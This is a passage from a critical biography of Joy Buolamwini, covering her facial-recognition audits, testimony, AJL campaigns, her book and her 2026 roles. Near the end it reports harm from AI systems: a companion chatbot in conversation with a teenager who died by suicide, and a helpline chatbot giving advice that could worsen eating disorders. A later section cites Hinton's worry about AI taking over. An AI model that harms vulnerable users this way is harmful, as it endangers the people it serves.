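By then Buolamwini was arguing that better accuracy would not be enough. She opened her reply to Wood by saying that people can abuse even accurate systems. A program that recognizes everyone perfectly would be a better tool for following protesters or tracking a minority than one that makes mistakes. Companies could have answered a complaint about error rates alone by collecting more photographs of Black women. Raji and colleagues described a problem with that remedy too, since IBM built a more diverse dataset from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them to that use for face recognition.

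Buolamwini first tried to restrict the use of facial analysis software through a voluntary pledge. In December 2018, AJL and the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law launched the Safe Face Pledge. Companies that signed promised to keep their software out of lethal weapons and secret government surveillance, to check it for bias and to be open about who used it. A few small firms signed, but Amazon, IBM and Microsoft did not, and AJL later closed the pledge. This is a good argument for legislation, since the companies whose promises would have mattered most were free not to sign.

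Buolamwini testified to the House oversight committee on 22 May 2019 and to the House science committee on 26 June. In her written statement for the June hearing, she used two terms for the ways AI can treat people unequally.

"Error (in)equity" is about who suffers when a system fails. Buolamwini's examples included software that helps self-driving cars detect pedestrians. An Oxford researcher had tested 24 leading methods and found that they missed children more often than adults. A car maker could report a low overall miss rate while children bore more of the risk.

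"Exclusion overhead" is the extra time and effort people spend getting a system to accept them. Uber required its drivers to photograph themselves so that software could check their identities. One transgender driver had to do this more than 100 times in 18 months, pulling over and losing working time each time. Even if every check had eventually succeeded, the driver would have lost working time that other drivers did not. Uber eventually suspended the account.

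She used the term "the excoded" for people harmed by such systems. Her examples went beyond faces to include hiring software, welfare fingerprinting and a Pennsylvania program that predicted child neglect and flagged poor families more often. She asked Congress to require audits of AI that public agencies buy, with results broken down by combinations of characteristics such as race and gender. She also proposed a tax on companies that deploy AI widely, to pay for research independent of them. She estimated that a tax of 0.5% on the revenue of six large technology companies would raise $4.4 billion a year.

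The statement gives the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men in Gender Shades as 0.08%, but the correct figure is 0.8%. Later writers could easily copy this error.

In 2020 she and three other computer scientists, Erik Learned-Miller, Vicente Ordóñez and Jamie Morgenstern, made a more detailed proposal. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, they wanted a federal office to regulate face recognition roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical products. The office would sort uses into categories, so that unlocking a phone need not fall under the same rules as searching a crowd.

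### The 2020 decisions on police sales

In June 2020, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon announced different restrictions on face recognition, though biographies often credit Buolamwini's research with compelling all three to stop selling it to police.

IBM went furthest. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software to anyone. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition's face recognition. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not start until there was a national law.

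The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May, demonstrations against racist policing spread across the country, and in the following weeks all three companies acted within four days of one another. By then, Gender Shades had been public for more than two years and *Actionable Auditing* for well over one, during which Amazon had defended police use.

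Still, the research had given people something to demand. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Gender Shades in its campaign against police face recognition, and Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies, including the FBI. Shareholders also cited it when they asked Amazon to stop selling to police. Without that work, the companies might have answered the protests with a donation or a statement. "Compelled" is too strong, but Buolamwini deserves a share of the credit, along with Raji, Gebru, the ACLU and the protesters.

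The restrictions have lasted, but with some large gaps. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. The pause applies to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, but allows searches for missing people. In early 2024, reporters found that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Microsoft wrote its ban on use by American police departments into the terms of its face service. In 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the service's gender classifier, the product Buolamwini had tested. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to work on a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. It said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

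### The doctorate and the evocative audit

Buolamwini's adviser, Zuckerman (2021), writes in *Hope and Joy* that a doctoral thesis about the audits alone would have been "pretty easy" and that she did something braver. She defended the thesis in October 2021 and received the degree in 2022. MIT Media Lab's *Joy Buolamwini Dissertation Defense* lists the other examiners as the computer scientists Hal Abelson and Latanya Sweeney and the data scholar Catherine D'Ignazio. Zuckerman customarily gave successful candidates a plastic sword. Earlier students had fought him with theirs, but he and Buolamwini crossed swords and hugged.

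The thesis compares algorithmic audits with what Buolamwini calls evocative audits. An algorithmic audit tests a system on many cases and reports how often it fails for each group. An evocative audit uses art and individual cases to show what a failure means to the person it affects. It has to include a "counter-demo", a recorded demonstration of a product going wrong, and Buolamwini's first counter-demo was the one with the white mask.

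Her main example is *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, a video poem from 2018. Literary Hub's *AI, Ain’t I a Woman?*, an extract from her later book, describes how she made it. She first asked Raji to run pictures of the cast of *Black Panther* through five companies' software. IBM's software estimated that Angela Bassett, then in her late fifties, was between 18 and 24. Colleagues found the results funny, and Buolamwini realized that film characters were too far from ordinary life to make people care.

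So she tested the software on photographs of Black women who mattered to her. It labeled Serena Williams male and found no face in a picture of the young Oprah Winfrey. One label for a photograph of Michelle Obama as a schoolgirl was "toupee". Google's software labeled Sojourner Truth, who campaigned against slavery and for women's rights, a "gentleman". Buolamwini wrote a script explaining the errors, but a teaching assistant in a film class suggested that she try a poem. She read the poem over screen recordings of the companies' own online demos, so viewers could watch each product give the wrong answer. The poem's title comes from Truth's 1851 speech.

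The video shows much better than a table why someone might mind being mislabeled, but it can't show how often that happens. Buolamwini chose the pictures in it, and some were old photographs quite unlike those the companies expected customers to upload. The video also mixes failures of face detection, gender classification and general image labeling. Most people will never read Gender Shades, which does give error rates.

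Buolamwini argues in the thesis that the two methods complement each other. Algorithmic audits give systematic evidence of discrimination, but their numbers don't show how it harms people and may not persuade anyone to act. Evocative audits make that harm visible to people outside universities. She draws on Black feminist scholars who defend personal experience as a source of knowledge, and she describes the limitations and risks of both methods. Zuckerman notes that it is hard to generalize from an evocative audit because it has a sample of one.

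He also says the white mask is the reason Gender Shades became so well known. That's plausible, but he was her adviser, and the 34.7% error rate made headlines without the mask. The mask story is about face detection and Gender Shades tested gender classification, though people who know both can easily think the study proved what happened with the mask.

### Coded Bias and the growth of AJL

Buolamwini reached her largest audience through *Coded Bias*, a documentary by Shalini Kantayya that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020. It follows her from the white mask to her first appearance before Congress. It also follows tenants in Brooklyn fighting their landlord's plan to install face recognition, campaigners against police trials of the technology in London, and others who opposed such systems where they lived and worked. Their stories show harm caused by using these systems,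 something her error rates could not measure.

American public television broadcast *Coded Bias* in March 2021, and Netflix released it worldwide in April. Netflix then had about 200 million subscribers, though far fewer will have watched the film. Her TED talk had a little over a million views by mid-2019, and her thesis gives the same figure for the combined reach of Gender Shades and *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*. The film is easy to confuse with *The Coded Gaze*, her own 2016 short film, and even Zuckerman mixed up the titles.

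AJL grew over the same years. It had begun as one graduate student's project, but in April 2019 Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* described it as a coalition of scholars and activists. By 2022 it had its own researchers, and its work extended beyond systems that analyze faces.

One of the Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 reports returned to an aim the group had at its launch, which was to give people somewhere to report harm. Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues, including Raji and Buolamwini, examined whether similar schemes could uncover algorithmic harms. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a paper presented that June, examined auditing itself. Audits had become popular, but according to the League they remained poorly defined, so a company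 could call almost any check an audit.

AJL also campaigned against the Internal Revenue Service's use of face recognition. In January 2022 Buolamwini wrote in The Atlantic that the agency should stop making taxpayers use the technology, supplied by the company ID.me, to open online accounts. Members of Congress from both parties also objected, and on 7 February the agency said it would move away from the system.

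## The book, honours and present roles, 2023–2026

Random House published Buolamwini's first book, *Unmasking AI*, on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. She remembered people losing interest when she mentioned algorithmic discrimination. By the time the book came out, the president had asked for her opinion, and the head of OpenAI was about to appear on stage with her.

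### Unmasking AI

The book is part memoir and part argument for controlling how companies and governments use AI. It follows her from childhood to the MIT audits and includes her poems. She told Design Matters that she had long feared people would take her research less seriously if they saw her art. The memoir works much like her evocative audits, though she is the only witness to many of its episodes.

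Her main claim is that better engineering alone can't fix the coded gaze. She also warns about "context collapse", which happens when people use a system built for one purpose or group on another. Her example is a Canadian startup that tried to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech recordings. It trained its software on native English speakers. When it tested the software on native French speakers, the software wrongly classified some of them as having the disease. The error was unintentional and had nothing to do with faces or skin.

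Buolamwini had already used "the excoded" in Congress to describe people harmed by algorithmic systems, and around the book's release she applied the term more widely. In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), an interview with Nabiha Syed of the news site The Markup, her first example was Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested on suspicion of robbery and carjacking after a false face recognition match. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. Buolamwini also included people whose professions AI threatens, and the actor Tom Hanks, after an advertiser used an AI-generated copy of him to promote a service he had not endorsed.

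"We can all be excoded," she told Syed. Using the word so broadly is a good way to recruit allies, but makes it less useful for describing who is most at risk. A jailed pregnant woman and a film star with an unwanted advertisement have very different problems, and Buolamwini's research had shown that AI's errors do not affect everyone equally.

The book became a national bestseller, and Booklist gave it a starred review (*Book Review*, 2023). In a longer review, *Exposing Biases in AI* (2025), Mariofanna Milanova, a computer scientist at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, praises Buolamwini for examining how racism, sexism, colorism and ableism overlap in AI systems. Milanova lists the book's remedies as independent audits, more representative datasets, regulation and continuous learning. The last chapter, "Cups of Hope", especially inspired her because it encourages readers to keep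 going after setbacks.

Milanova is a Fulbright scholar writing about another Fulbright scholar in a journal for the program, and she finds nothing to criticize. Her list of remedies could leave readers thinking that better data would solve most of the problem, a view Buolamwini had long rejected.

Her newer concerns included software that generates pictures and voices. In WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, she cited a test of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Prompts for high-paying jobs mostly produced lighter-skinned men, while prompts for drug dealers, terrorists or inmates typically produced darker-skinned men. She also wanted artists to have what she called the four Cs: consent, compensation, control and credit. These demands concern the work that companies used to train the generator, so they would still apply if its pictures were balanced.

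### Present harms and human survival

In 2023 many AI researchers and executives were warning that future systems could cause human extinction. When Eliza Strickland of the magazine IEEE Spectrum asked about this in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini said the "x-risk" that concerned her was "the x-risk of being excoded". Her reasons were that militaries could let AI decide whom to kill, and that AI could kill people slowly by helping to deny them health care, housing or work. In the book she writes that AI does not need superintelligence to have "fatal outcomes on individual lives". She told Syed that four-legged robots carrying guns haunted her sleep.

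Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, ranks the risks in the opposite order. He had told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author, were less "existentially serious" than AI taking over. When asked about that remark for Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), he said that AI becoming much smarter than humans and replacing them was a more serious threat, though bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

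Buolamwini's answer to Strickland changes the meaning of "x-risk", so it doesn't rebut Hinton. Today's systems can kill people without being superintelligent, so governments shouldn't wait for superintelligence before they act. But that danger isn't evidence about whether a superintelligent system could be controlled. Hinton agrees that action is urgent, so they disagree mostly about which danger to address first when time and money are short.

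Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether such warnings redirect funding or regulators' attention, which matter more to an organization like AJL.

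### Advice to Biden and the executive order

Biden met Buolamwini and several other AI specialists at a closed-door roundtable in San Francisco in June 2023. She told him that schools, hospitals and police were increasingly using biometrics, which identify people by their faces and other physical characteristics. She described the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match, and raised the spread of face scans at airports. Some biographies call her an adviser to Biden on his executive order on AI, which suggests a formal position rather than participation in one roundtable.

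Biden's order, signed on 30 October, told federal agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, among many other things. Buolamwini was encouraged that it built on the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. But she told Syed that the order mostly affected government agencies and areas that depend on federal money, and that the country needed laws that went beyond companies' voluntary commitments.

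She also thought that most discussions of AI policy left out redress, or what happens to people a system has already harmed. Testing can reduce false matches, for example, but it does not help someone who has already spent a night in jail because of one.

A week after the order, Buolamwini discussed regulation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in San Francisco. The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023) reports that both wanted government to play a part. Altman said companies like his were responsible for gathering views from different countries and communities. Buolamwini replied that governments had to step in because "their interest should be the public interest". She thought companies would be more careful if they faced consequences for mistakes, such as a translation tool labelling someone a terrorist when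 translating a post about their faith. A student in the audience, Emily Tianshi, complained that Altman talked as if he had no direct control over the harms that worried him.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without Congress, so Buolamwini had been right that an executive order was a weak substitute for legislation. By May she was worried about a bill in Congress that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. She told Design Matters that campaigners had made most of their progress on face recognition in cities and states, and that the bill would undo it. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

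She has also cited the European Union's AI Act as a model, telling Syed in 2023 that it would keep live face recognition out of public spaces. The version that became law in 2024 is narrower. It restricts police use of live face recognition in public but allows exceptions, including searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes. It doesn't ban airport checks in which a camera compares a traveler with a passport photograph.

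### Honors

A few of Buolamwini's many awards show how her reputation changed. She was still a doctoral student in 2019, the year of her dispute with Amazon, when Fortune put her on its list of the world's 50 greatest leaders and called her "the conscience of the A.I. revolution". Later that year TIME included her in its first TIME100 Next, a list of rising figures.

In September 2023, TIME named Buolamwini to the first TIME100 AI, its list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence. This list is separate from the general TIME100, although some biographies confuse the two by calling her one of TIME's 100 most influential people.

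In March 2024 Buolamwini received the NAACP–Archewell Foundation Digital Civil Rights Award, which recognizes people who use technology to advance civil and human rights and came with $100,000 for new work. Archewell is the foundation of Prince Harry and the Duchess of Sussex. In June Dartmouth College gave her an honorary Doctor of Science degree for exposing bias in AI systems and working to prevent harm from them. Knox College in Illinois had already given her an honorary degree.

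Her University of Oxford profile, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, lists several of these honors. It also repeats the exaggerated claim that her research "compelled" three technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police. In 2023 she told Syed, more cautiously, that the American companies she had audited had stepped back "in varying capacities", though in 2025 she said without qualification that they had stopped.

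### Face scans at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses cameras at airport checkpoints to compare travelers' faces with the photographs on their identity documents. Travelers can refuse the face scan and ask an officer to check their documents in the usual way. The agency plans to expand the scans to more than 400 airports.

AJL's Freedom Flyers campaign asks travelers to refuse airport face scans and report what happened, and surveys them on whether they saw a sign explaining that they could refuse. Buolamwini told Design Matters that the results showed travelers often didn't notice the signs, and that some signs faced the wrong way or were in another language. On one sign, the part that pulls out hid the words about opting out. One man reported that officers had scanned his autistic son against his son's will. Buolamwini's own parents refused a scan on her advice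 and felt humiliated in the line.

She gave no figures, and people who have had a bad experience are more likely to report it, so the campaign's stories can't show how often officers ignore or intimidate travelers. But the signs matter even without an exact count. Buolamwini says officials cite the small number of refusals as evidence that people accept the scans. That argument works only if travelers know they can refuse, and many have a plane to catch and an officer telling them to face the camera.

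In 2024 she took the results and some of the stories to Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, whose department includes the TSA. By her account, the department promised that in spring 2025 it would add wording to the kiosks about the right to opt out. Mayorkas left office that January. When Buolamwini told the story in late May, she called the promise a good step but did not say whether the department had kept it. PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters* (2026) reposted the interview in July 2026, which makes her remarks look more recent than they are.

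Her larger fear is that airport scans will get people used to face recognition everywhere. She said the airport system was "one line of code" away from mass surveillance. That is an exaggeration, because searching for people in a crowd also requires a database of faces and well-placed cameras. But much of what such a system would need already exists, since the government has millions of passport photographs and border officers use them for face recognition.

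### The world tour and chatbots

In 2024 Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI invited Buolamwini to join the first group in its Accelerator Fellowship Programme. The institute asked what she wanted to do, when, and what resources she needed. She told Design Matters that this sounded like a blank check, and she proposed a world tour for the fifth anniversary of *Coded Bias*, the documentary about her work.

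The tour began in Paris in 2025 and visited six continents, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global ‘Coded Bias’ World Tour* (2026). The screening at Rhodes House in Oxford was full, and the Kenyan nonprofit Ushahidi helped host one in Nairobi. A smaller stop was the public library in Oxford, Mississippi, where Buolamwini had watched puppet shows as a child. The tour produced *Local Voices*, a series of videos about how people in different places were dealing with AI.

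Buolamwini told Design Matters that the film was as relevant as ever in 2025, because software now helps assess job and loan applicants and transcribes what patients tell their doctors.

In November 2025 she attended a Vatican conference on children's dignity in the age of AI and gave Pope Leo XIV a copy of *Unmasking AI*. At the tour's online finale on 27 February 2026, AJL gave its first Global AI Justice Award, with $5,000, to Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Garcia sued the company and has campaigned for protections against chatbots that imitate human relationships.

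The award took AJL well beyond its original subject. Reports from users and their families might reveal that a chatbot was dangerous to a lonely teenager, which an audit like Gender Shades would not. AJL has been building a website to collect such reports, and Buolamwini described the site to Syed as an early warning system for new harms.

She had already used another chatbot as a warning when she spoke to Design Matters in 2025. The National Eating Disorders Association had decided to replace its helpline staff with a chatbot, but soon had to shut it down because it was giving advice that could make eating disorders worse. She expected government agencies that were cutting staff to repeat the mistake.

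### Her roles in 2026

Buolamwini is still closely identified with AJL, but her title varies between sources. Anghami's 2023 listing for the DataFramed podcast, *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, calls her "Artist-in-Chief and President". A World Economic Forum profile marked 2024 lists her as "Founder and Executive Director". Oxford's March 2026 announcement describes her only as "founder", which is the safest description.

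In 2025 she joined the board of the Legal Defense Fund, which fights racial discrimination through litigation, research and advocacy. Thurgood Marshall founded it in 1940 as part of the NAACP, and it has been a separate organization since 1957. MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini elected to the Legal Defense Fund Board of Directors* says she will contribute her knowledge of AI accountability and of how new technology affects civil rights. The seat gives her a say in running an organization that can take cases to court, which she can't do through AJL's audits and films.

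Her position at Oxford is less certain. In its announcement, the Media Lab called her a "recent member" of the fellowship program, which could mean she had just joined or just left. Oxford still called her a fellow on 19 March 2026, after the tour had ended, but gave no end date. Biographers writing since then should describe her as one of the program's first fellows, without implying that she still holds the post.
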